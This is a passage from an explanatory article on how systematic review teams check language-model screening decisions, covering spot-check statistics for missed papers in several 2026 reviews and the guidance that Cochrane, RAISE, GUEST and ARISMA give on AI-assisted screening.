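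It also makes one result in the table of pairs hard to interpret. The students and GPT-5.4 both lost 20 of the same papers, twice as many as expected by chance, while neither shared more losses with Figalová than expected. The students and the model may have shared a weakness, since both worked from the written manual and had less subject knowledge than Figalová. But the same pattern would appear if some papers were eligible only on Figalová's reading of the criteria. A second person assessing the full texts independently could have shown which explanation was right.

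GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage because the researchers used ChatGPT to help write the prompt that all the models received. Gemini 3's weaker results may partly reflect instructions that suited a different model.

The exact figures will not carry over to other reviews. At least 28% of the 1,131 records were eligible, far more than in a typical search, because Figalová had already removed the obvious rejects by title. The topic also leaves more room for disagreement than most. On the stem cell review, where the criteria required randomised trials of one treatment for one condition, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 5% of the relevant papers at every batch size they could handle. Recall figures don't show whether repeated runs would share as many of their misses on a topic like that.

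The title screen is the least examined step. Figalová kept any record whose title left room for doubt, but nobody else looked at the 4,160 discarded records. If 1% of them were eligible, the review lost about 42 papers at this step, nearly as many as Figalová lost when screening the abstracts.

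## What spot checks established in three published reviews

A team that lets a model reject thousands of records can rarely reread them all, so people re-screen a sample. Three software engineering papers from 2026 describe their checks in enough detail to recalculate the results. One reports 99% recall and another 100%, but their samples are also consistent with much lower recall. The third checked only the papers on which its automatic labels disagreed.

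### One error among 207 rejected records

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews research on using language models as test oracles, the parts of software tests that judge whether the software behaves correctly. The search returned 2,245 different records. Claude Opus 4.8 screened their titles and abstracts, with instructions to keep any record it could not confidently reject. It kept 178 and rejected 2,067.

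Mughal and Bilal then each screened the same 385 records. These were all 178 that the model had kept and a random 10% of its rejections, spread across the reasons for rejection. Neither could see the model's decisions or the other person's. They settled on 115 records for full-text reading. The model had kept 114 of these and rejected one.

One error in 207 rejections is a false omission rate of 0.48%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 2.66%. If the same rate holds for the 1,860 unchecked rejections, the model wrongly rejected about nine more records. At the upper limit of the interval, it would be about 50.

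The paper also reports the model's recall as 99.1% (114 of 115). This figure covers only the 385 records in the check, which included every record the model kept but only a tenth of those it rejected. The one missed record therefore represents about ten missed records in the full set. Recall over all 2,245 records was probably nearer 92%, and the interval for the false omission rate is consistent with recall from about 69% to 99%.

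The way Mughal and Bilal settled disagreements may also have lowered the error count. When one answered "maybe" and the other "exclude", they counted the record as irrelevant. The model was instructed to keep doubtful records, so it may have been wrong to reject some of these.

Full-text reading would have excluded many of the missed records anyway. Only 54 of the 114 different papers read in full were eligible, so nine missed records correspond to about four missed studies. Mughal and Bilal argue that four more studies would hardly affect a review of 83. At worst, the 42 studies whose oracles need no written specification would go from a narrow majority to a narrow minority. But Mughal and Bilal don't repeat this calculation for the upper end of their interval, where 50 missed records would mean about 24 missed studies. That would be enough to change the review's ranking of oracle types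 if most of them were of the same type.

### Turning a false omission rate into recall

If a model kept *K* relevant papers and rejected *E* records, and a share *F* of those rejections were wrong, then

recall = *K* / (*K* + *F* × *E*).

For the test-oracle review, this gives 114 / (114 + 0.0048 × 2,067) = 0.92.

A review can have a much higher false omission rate than another and still have better recall. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) had a second reader re-screen 122 of the 591 records that their review still excluded after an earlier round of corrections. Seven were eligible. The estimated false omission rate was 4.5%, about nine times as high as Mughal and Bilal's, but it implied only about 21 missing papers because the review had excluded few records. The review included 1,522 papers, so its estimated recall was 98.6%.

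The sample also needs weighting if some groups had a better chance of selection than others. Seven out of 122 is 5.7%, not 4.5%. But Nong and colleagues had checked at least two records from each of 41 categories of exclusion, which over-represented the small categories. They corrected for this by weighting each category by its size:

*F* = Σₕ (*N*ₕ / *N*) × (*k*ₕ / *n*ₕ),

where category *h* has *N*ₕ of the *N* exclusions, and the reader checked *n*ₕ of them and found *k*ₕ errors.

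Unweighted recall can be too low as well as too high. In *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a reviewer checked 120 of the 1,870 records that a screening rule had included and 120 of the 840 it had excluded. The published estimates imply that about 75 of the checked inclusions and 11 of the checked exclusions were eligible, which gives an unweighted recall of 87%. But each checked inclusion represents about 16 records, compared with only 7 for each checked exclusion. Weighting the results accordingly raises recall to about 94% and implies that the rule wrongly excluded an estimated 77 eligible records.

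### A perfect score from 24 papers

*A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (Chochlov, English and Buckley, 2026) reviews existing reviews of language models that write code. After selecting 37 papers by hand, Chochlov et al. collected 2,769 more records by following references and citations. GPT-4o screened these records, keeping 31 and rejecting 2,738.

Chochlov checked 100 of the decisions, made up of all 31 inclusions and 69 randomly chosen rejections. A random sample of 100 decisions would have contained only about one relevant paper. Of the inclusions, 24 were relevant, and none of the rejections were. The paper reports a recall of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.00.

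That interval assumes that the 24 papers were a random draw from all the relevant ones. They all came from the records that GPT-4o had kept, so they provide no evidence about the relevant papers it rejected. Only the 69 checked rejections do. Chochlov and colleagues calculate that a sample of that size with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 4.25%. At that rate, the 2,669 unchecked rejections would include about 113 relevant papers, and recall would be 24 out of 137, or 18%.

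Recall was probably not that low, but the check would often have missed smaller losses too. If GPT-4o had wrongly rejected 24 relevant papers, as many as it found, a random sample of 69 rejections would still have included none of them 54% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that recall was at least 90%, Chochlov would have had to check about 1,730 rejections without finding a relevant one.

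The team's decision to stop following references after one round still holds up. They stopped because fewer than 5% of the records were relevant, and the share would have been just under 5% even with 113 more relevant papers.

The table compares the four checks, using figures calculated from the published counts.

| Check | Rejections checked | Relevant among them | Relevant papers kept | Estimated recall | Lowest recall compatible with the sample |
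|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mughal and Bilal | 207 of 2,067 | 1 | 114 | 92% | 69% |
| Chochlov and colleagues | 69 of 2,738 | 0 | 24 | 100% | 18% |
| Nong and colleagues | 122 of 591 | 7 | 1,522 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| *The Illusion of Replacement* | 120 of 840 | 11 | about 1,170 | 94% | about 90% |

The two checks that found the most errors provide the best evidence of high recall.

### How large a clean sample has to be

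If a share *p* of the rejected papers is relevant, the chance that a random sample of *n* rejections contains no relevant papers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* checks find no errors, the error rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 300 with no errors, the upper limit is about 1%.

When teams check a sample of the rejected records, often 10%, the number checked matters more than the percentage. In *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, Claude proposed excluding 663 of 687 records. A re-screening of 66 of these found no errors. By the rule of three, up to 4.5% of the rejections could still be wrong, or about 27 of the 597 outside the sample. The sample alone therefore could not rule out that Claude had wrongly rejected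 more records than the 24 it proposed for inclusion or full-text reading.

It is better to start from the number of lost papers the team could accept. Suppose a model has rejected 5,000 records and the team wants 95% confidence that fewer than 10 are relevant. If exactly 10 were relevant, each would have a chance of about 1 − *n*/5,000 of staying out of a sample of *n*. The chance that all ten stay out is

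(1 − *n*/5,000)¹⁰,

which falls to 5% when *n* is about 1,300. The team must check that many records without finding a relevant one. The rule of three gives 1,500, which is slightly too many because it ignores how much of the pile the sample has already covered.

| Rejections checked out of 5,000, none relevant | Relevant papers that could remain (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 146 |
| 300 | 48 |
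| 500 | 28 |
| 1,300 | 9 |
| 2,300 | 4 |
| 4,750 | 0 |

Checking 1,300 records is a lot of work, and if the team finds one relevant paper among them, it has to check about 2,000 in total, without finding a second, before it can make the same claim. A limit of 10 lost papers may be needlessly strict for a review with 500 relevant papers, where checking 300 records and finding nothing relevant could be enough. If a review has only 20 relevant papers, losing even nine would be serious, and screening everything by hand may be simpler.

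### Papers on which every label agreed

*Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues, 2026) examines who publishes research that uses language models. It is a bibliometric study, which counts papers instead of combining their results, but like a systematic review it required selecting the relevant papers. The candidates were all 1,918 papers published between 2019 and 2026 in two tracks of ICSE, a leading software engineering conference.

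A keyword search, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labeled every paper using only its title and abstract. The researchers decided by hand on the 171 papers where the labels differed, and accepted the other 1,747 without checking them. They ended up with 488 papers that used language models.

Checking papers on which the labels disagree is a good way to find errors, since the labels cannot all be right, but it gives no error rate for the papers on which they agree. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a paper that all three methods missed may remain undetected. A likely example is a paper about a bug-repair tool that names the tool's language model only in the full text. The abstract would contain no match for the keyword search and nothing to lead either model to include the paper.

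Two models later read the full text of all 488 included papers to record whether each study used open-weight models, commercial ones or both, and this step could have exposed wrong inclusions. There was no such step for the papers with three negative labels.

This later step does provide an error rate for labels on which two models agreed. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label to 404 papers. The researchers checked 81 of these and found three errors, or 3.7%. All three papers had used both kinds of model but were labelled as using only one. The researchers corrected these labels, but at that rate about 12 of the 323 unchecked papers are also mislabelled. If those errors are of the same kind, the review slightly undercounts papers that use both.

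The 3.7% cannot be applied to the first step, which used different labels and much shorter texts. A separate check of that step would have been feasible. At least 1,259 papers had three negative labels, and reading 300 of them without finding an error would have indicated a loss of at most about 1%, or roughly 13 papers.

### Looking where errors are likely

A random sample is the right way to estimate how many papers are missing, but it recovers few of them. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) rechecked excluded records because tired screeners might have made mistakes. The recheck went from the highest relevance score down and stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row. It covered 220 of 1,831 records and restored 20. A random sample of 220 would have contained only two or three of those 20.

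The result is weak evidence about the 1,611 records that were not reread. Applying the 9% error rate to them would greatly exaggerate the number of relevant papers missed, because the records were ordered by score, with the least promising last. A team that wants to recover missed papers and also estimate how many there are can recheck the top of the list first and then draw a random sample from the rest.

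Reviewers can also use a model's stated confidence to choose which rejections to recheck. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 screen 3,035 records and rate its confidence in each decision. They ran the model again on 2,497 rejections with medium or high confidence, which recovered 25 papers. They then took a random sample of 150 from the 2,343 records it rejected again.

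None of the 90 high-confidence rejections in this sample was relevant. Nine of the 60 medium-confidence rejections looked possibly relevant, but their full texts ruled them out. Although the sample contained no relevant papers, Li and colleagues took the nine doubtful cases as a warning and reviewed all the remaining medium-confidence rejections. They found 12 additional relevant papers.

The remaining high-confidence rejections were not rechecked. Finding no errors in a sample of 90 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 4%, or 40 wrongly rejected papers per 1,000 records in the group. It is reasonable to expect fewer, since the model was more certain about these records, but the sample is too small to show this.

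Teams can also estimate recall by mixing papers they already know to be relevant into the records and counting how many the model keeps. If it keeps all 20 of 20, recall for papers of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. To show 95% recall, it would have to keep all of about 60. Chochlov and colleagues tested their search query in a similar way, but with only two papers. The query found both, which would happen a quarter of the time even if it found only half of the relevant literature, so the test can serve only as a sanity check, which is how they describe it.

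Testing the model with planted papers that the team already knows probably overstates its recall, because those papers are often well known and clearly worded, and the model may have been trained on them. Relevant papers that a human screener overlooked would make a harder and more useful test.

Citation searching can recover a wrongly rejected paper because it does not depend on the model's decision. Without it, the estimated 77 records lost in *The Illusion of Replacement* would have stayed lost. But Affengruber and colleagues found only one study that had tested recovery methods, and they rated it at high risk of bias. That study covered a single scoping review, in which checking reference lists recovered all 11 wrongly excluded publications, while contacting key authors and searching journal websites recovered none.

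Searching reference lists will not find a paper that nobody has cited yet. A person should also screen the citation search results, or at least any record the model has already rejected, because the same model with the same prompt may well reject it again.

### Keeping the model's answer hidden

A checker who sees "exclude: no test oracle" beside an abstract may read it with that answer in mind. This tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, which psychologists call anchoring, would make a model's rejections look more accurate than they are. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making*, a study of abstract screening, warns that cues such as an AI's appraisal or a journal's prestige can still influence the people who make the final decision.

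Hiding the model's decisions from a checker is not enough if the sample contains only rejections, because the checker then knows every decision anyway. Mughal and Bilal avoided this by screening inclusions and rejections together. Nong and colleagues hid the original reasons for exclusion from their readers, who may still have known that every record had once been excluded. Even so, the readers restored more than a quarter of the records.

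Li and colleagues showed reviewers Claude's answers for 262 uncertain records to focus their attention. Claude had recommended including 237 of these, and the team kept 220 of the 262. Anchoring may explain some of that agreement, but nobody screened the same records without seeing the answers, so we can't tell how much.

The model's reasons are useful once the checker has made a decision. In the study by Mäntylä and colleagues, two people both overlooked a paper mainly about time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and changed their decision after reading the model's explanation. A checker should therefore record a decision before seeing the model's reason, and see it only for records where the checker and the model disagree. The team should save both the first and the final decision, since only the first shows how often an independent reader disagrees with the model.

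### What to do when the check finds an error

When a check of a random sample finds a wrongly rejected paper, the team needs to restore it, find out why the model rejected it, and look for other rejections with the same cause. An error in a random sample suggests that there are more outside it.

Nong and colleagues ran a large-scale spot check. They had screened their records with keyword rules, an AI assistant and their own reading. An automatic tagger also sorted the papers by the type of data they offered, and the team had looked for each type only among the papers with the matching tag. For one rare type, they had found only one contribution this way. When they searched all the included papers for that type, they found six contributions that the tagger had put elsewhere.

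The team then re-screened all 808 excluded records and restored 217. Of these, 155 contained material that can be run, such as working exploits, and 54 contained records of what a program or an AI agent did. The original screening had therefore biased the review against these kinds of research. The team could not have seen this pattern from one or two errors in a small sample.

During the re-screening, the team also found that the criterion for papers about attacks and defences was vague. They tightened it and reassessed every record it affected. The second reader then checked a new sample of 122 records, none of which that reader had originally excluded. Judging by the final figures, the original screening had found about 84% of the eligible papers in the pool (1,298 of roughly 1,543).

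The new sample was necessary because retesting the same records would mainly have shown that the team had fixed the errors it already knew about.

A team can also accept the error and report it. Mughal and Bilal listed the roughly nine records they had probably missed as a threat to validity, and published the sampled decisions. That was honest, but another 207 checks would have been worth the effort. If Mughal and Bilal had found no further errors, the upper estimate would have fallen from 50 missed records to about 22.

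If the errors are frequent, the team may have to stop using the model. That is easier early in the screening. The stop rule of Hilkenmeier and colleagues allows for this by relying on the 10% to 20% of records that people screen first. How well that first batch tests the model depends on how many relevant papers it contains. In a set of 2,500 records of which 2% are relevant, a 10% batch contains about five relevant papers. A model that misses one relevant paper in four would still have a 24% chance of keeping all five.

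### What no spot check can repair

A check of rejected records covers only what the search returned. Mughal and Bilal found 29 of their 83 studies through citation searching, not in the original 2,245 records. That is far more than the four or so studies they probably lost through the model's screening, although some of the 29 may have appeared after the database search. Nong and colleagues listed 37 datasets and similar resources that they knew by name. Their topic searches had found only six of these, partly because of date limits. Their recall of 98.6% applies only to papers that reached the pool.

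Rereading an abstract also cannot supply facts that it omits. In the test-oracle review, reviewers often needed the full text to tell whether the language model in a paper supplied the oracle or did some other part of the testing. This criterion accounted for 55 of the 60 rejections at the full-text stage. Abstracts that vague may also have led the screening model and both checkers to reject eligible papers. To find out, the team would have needed to read the full text of some records rejected on their abstracts. Checkers also make mistakes, so a sample in which they found no errors may still contain a relevant paper that was wrongly rejected.

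A spot check's result applies only to the decisions the team sampled. If the team changes the prompt, or the provider replaces the model, the new rejections need a new sample. Nong and colleagues used an AI assistant in interactive sessions to make 668 of their screening decisions, so they have no single prompt or model version to report. They published a reason for each decision, so readers can dispute individual decisions, but nobody can repeat the same screening on next year's papers.

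## What Cochrane and software engineering methodologists ask of review teams

The teams behind these three reviews decided for themselves, after the model had screened, how much to check. Under guidance published since late 2025, teams should have more evidence before the model screens. All of this guidance holds review authors responsible for the model's mistakes. The guidance documents differ on whether a model may replace a human screener, and there is no agreed limit yet on how many relevant papers a team may miss.

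### What medical reviewers have to demonstrate

Cochrane wrote its position jointly with JBI, the Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. People must oversee the AI, and authors must report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible.

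Review authors are accountable for choosing to use a model, for how they use it and for its effect on the findings. The statement also calls on companies that make screening tools to publish how they tested them, but the review team is still responsible if it misses an important trial.

As evidence for using a tool, teams can cite either a published evaluation or a review of similar scope that used the same tool with good justification. Whether they also need to test it on their own records depends on how certain they are that it will work. Published figures are a weak basis for that certainty because recall varies widely between reviews.

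The joint statement draws on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three papers by more than 30 authors. The fourth version came out in March 2026 (Cochrane, 2026). Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, are stricter about testing than the joint statement. They accept that a person need only check the output when a model drafts text or translates a search query, but for screening they want the team to measure the tool's performance within the review itself.

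RAISE also includes a framework for deciding whether to use a tool. As Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools* summarises it, the team asks what the tool is for, where its training and test data came from, whether it performs well enough, whether the team is able to use it, and how open its makers are about licences and documentation. If strong evidence supports this particular use and the risks are well understood, the team can proceed. If the evidence has gaps, the team can proceed with extra monitoring. If nobody has validated the tool for this use, the team should not proceed.

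The framework does not define "well enough". Thomas and Hair acknowledge that reviewers have not agreed on how well a tool must perform, or on how confident a team must be that it does. Two teams could therefore see the same recall of 90%, make opposite decisions and both comply with the framework.

### A trial against two human readers

Kitchenham and colleagues give software engineers a more concrete procedure. GUEST contains 51 recommendations, of which 23 are specific to systematic reviews and 28 are general good practice. A team that wants a model to replace one of two screeners would proceed roughly as follows:

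1. The team sets an acceptable false negative rate, justifies it by the type of review and the needs of its users, and plans what to do if the model fails.
2. At least two people independently screen a random 5% to 20% of the records and agree on a decision for each.
3. The model screens the same records at least twice with the final prompt.
4. The team compares the two people with each other, and the model with each person and with the agreed decisions.
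5. If the results are good enough for this review, one person and the model screen the rest.

Setting the rate in advance stops a team that has spent weeks on its prompt from deciding that whatever recall it achieved is acceptable. But readers can only confirm that the team did this if they know when it set the rate. RAISE recommends registering such studies, but Kitchenham and colleagues did not adopt that recommendation because registration is not current practice in software engineering. A team could instead publish a dated protocol before the trial.

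The sample may also be too small to estimate recall precisely. In a search with 2,000 records, 100 of them relevant, a 5% sample contains about five relevant papers and a 20% sample about 20. If the model keeps 18 of those 20, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%.

Kitchenham and colleagues ask for confidence intervals and recommend calculating them by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing records from the sample and recalculating the score. This method fails when the model misses no relevant papers. If the sample has five relevant papers and the model keeps them all, every draw that contains a relevant paper gives a recall of 100%, so the interval has no width. An exact binomial calculation shows that the true recall could be as low as 55%.

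If the model fails the trial, the team can revise the prompt and test again, or return the work to people who have not yet screened those records. A second test needs new records, and Thomas and Hair likewise call for developing and evaluating prompts on separate data.

GUEST also asks teams to report all four counts (relevant and irrelevant papers, kept and excluded), along with the Matthews correlation coefficient and its cost-weighted version. It treats each new review as a case study of the tool, partly because the review's decisions are still unpublished, so the model cannot have learned them. Teams should record all human time, including time spent on prompts, so that claims about saved labour account for the time spent on the trial.

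Kitchenham and colleagues call GUEST preliminary. They developed it mainly through thought experiments, supported by a rapid review of existing guidelines and their own studies. Reanalysed screening data support its choice of measures, but Kitchenham and colleagues have not tested whether teams that follow the whole procedure miss fewer relevant papers.

### A stricter role for the model

In *ARISMA*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) cover the whole review process, including the search, for systematic reviews, scoping reviews and mapping studies. They revised their draft after consulting 21 researchers and information specialists. Like GUEST, ARISMA requires a team to test a model's eligibility decisions against human ones. It is firmer than GUEST that a model should assist reviewers and never replace one, and it requires that people be able to override the model.

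ARISMA also requires the review's protocol to include an appendix on AI that specifies the model version, the prompt, the performance test, and the rules for human oversight and for stopping. The team must date and justify any later change to its use of AI. A reader could then see whether the team relaxed its requirements after a disappointing trial.

One of Moghaddam and Alipour's examples of promising performance shows why GUEST calls for all four counts. In a review of opioid policies, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles, which left 1,738 for people to assess. The estimated "false-exclusion rate" was zero, with an upper bound of 5%. Moghaddam and Alipour do not specify whether this rate is the share of excluded articles that were relevant or the share of relevant articles that were excluded. Under the first definition, the bound allows for nearly 2,100 wrongly excluded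 articles, more than the number left to assess. Under the second, GPT-4 wrongly excluded at most one in 20 relevant articles.

### What a review has to report

Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to report:

- the tool's name and version, and the dates of use
- what the team used it for, and at which steps
- the evidence that it suits this review, including any trial
- how people verified its output
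- any financial or other interest the authors have in the tool, and who funds it
- its limitations, and the likely effect of each on the review

They also want teams to publish prompts, outputs, data and code where practical. For screening, the outputs would include the model's decision on each record, so that readers could look for missing papers. GUEST adds the model's settings, the way the team developed its prompt and the full cost of using the tool. Cochrane has introduced a subheading for AI use in all its reviews.

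Many teams probably do not report the tools they use. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of 253 respondents had used an automation tool, most often for screening. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which only about 5% of reviews reported using machine learning. The figures are not directly comparable, because many automation tools involve no machine learning and a respondent may have used one only once, but underreporting would help explain such a wide gap.

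### Cochrane's own test

Cochrane is now running a study, called CESAR, that could help set a standard for performance. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. They based it on adaptive platform trials, which compare several treatments with one control group and can add or drop treatments during the trial. In CESAR the treatments are AI tools, and the control is the conventional method, in which two trained researchers complete each step independently. The study tests each tool both as an aid to people and on its own.

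The study covers title-and-abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews. Developers submitted 48 proposals, and Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Cochrane gave double weight to how well a tool followed RAISE and how its makers had validated it. Gartlehner, who leads the study, discloses in the presentation *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, one of his employers, made an equity investment in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal ties to either tool.

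The CESAR researchers will run each fully automated task ten times within a day to measure how much recall varies. They will also measure how errors affect meta-analyses and certainty ratings. Cochrane calls CESAR the first study that aims to quantify these effects, although Dai and colleagues had already recalculated six lung surgery meta-analyses without the papers their models missed. CESAR should provide evidence from a wider range of topics.

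Because reviewers have no agreed standard, Gartlehner's team based the screening thresholds for its CESAR study on a survey of what reviewers expect. CESAR drops a tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 95%. The second threshold is demanding when the data are plentiful, because the interval is then narrow. Volunteers who screened alone in Gartlehner's 2020 trial had a recall of about 87%, with an interval from 81% to 91%, so CESAR would drop a tool that performed like them.

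A weak tool can stay in the study when there are few relevant papers. A tool that keeps 17 of 20 relevant papers has a recall of 85%, but its confidence interval extends to 97%. If it kept 170 of 200, the interval would end at about 90% and the study would drop it. Review updates may each add only a few relevant papers, so staying in the study does not necessarily show that a tool can reach 95% recall.

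The protocol appeared in a journal in August 2026. In September, Cochrane expected findings later in the year, but it has not yet published any.

### Where the guidance disagrees

| Guidance | May a model replace one of two screeners? | May it exclude papers alone? | How much checking is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flemyng and colleagues | Not ruled out, if the team can show that rigour will not suffer | Only with human oversight, in a form left to the team | Depends on the review's purpose and its tolerance for errors |
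| Thomas and Hair | No: "a companion, not a replacement" | Only with human oversight | A test within the review, with no agreed threshold |
| Kitchenham and colleagues | Possibly, after a successful trial | Perhaps in mapping studies | Two people screen 5% to 20% of the records before the team decides |
| Moghaddam and Alipour | No | People must be able to override it | A test against human decisions |

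Cochrane requires two people only for the final decision to include a study, so one person and a model would exceed its minimum for title-and-abstract screening. The joint statement contains no exception to the two-person requirement for AI.

Kitchenham and colleagues describe a procedure that can end with a model replacing a person, but they list as an open question whether this is justified and what level of agreement with people would justify it. Agreement is probably the wrong test, because in the gaze review GPT-5.4 often disagreed with Figalová yet recovered most of the eligible papers that Figalová had missed.

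A team that follows GUEST could count such recoveries, because two people and the model screen the same sample. But if the sample contains 20 relevant papers and one person misses 13% of them, the model has only two or three papers to recover. That is too few to settle the question from one review, but researchers could combine results from many reviews, which is a good reason to publish the counts.

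GUEST tells people to review all of a model's output, including its exclusions. Reading every rejected abstract would satisfy this but remove most of the saving in effort. Kitchenham and colleagues, however, think fully automated screening may be possible for mapping studies with well-defined criteria. The software engineering benchmark gives little support for this so far, since clearer criteria barely helped the models on its difficult reviews.

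### Whether delay justifies looser rules

A slow review can also miss evidence. Tahmasebi and colleagues note that some evidence may be out of date by the time a team finishes its review. A faster review that loses a few papers could be more useful to a doctor than a more complete one that arrives a year later.

The time a model saves depends on the size of the search. At Figalová's pace of about 57 records an hour, one person needs 35 hours to screen 2,000 records and about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, to screen 20,000. Two people can screen at the same time, so replacing one of them with a model reduces labour more than delay. Avoiding delay is therefore mainly a reason to let a model exclude papers alone in very large searches, where an unnoticed error could also remove the most papers.

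Flexibility is easier to justify when a review has only one screener. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second "reviewer" in rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone. Such a team would struggle to run GUEST's trial, which needs two human readers. But if the team keeps every paper that either the person or the model votes to include (a union rule), the model's mistakes only add papers to read, so a much lighter test is reasonable.

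A reviewer working alongside a model still has to screen as carefully as before. Someone who expects the model to catch mistakes may skim, and could then miss papers that the model also rejects. Kitchenham and colleagues also worry that, over time, researchers who hand over screening may lose the ability to judge whether a model has done it well.
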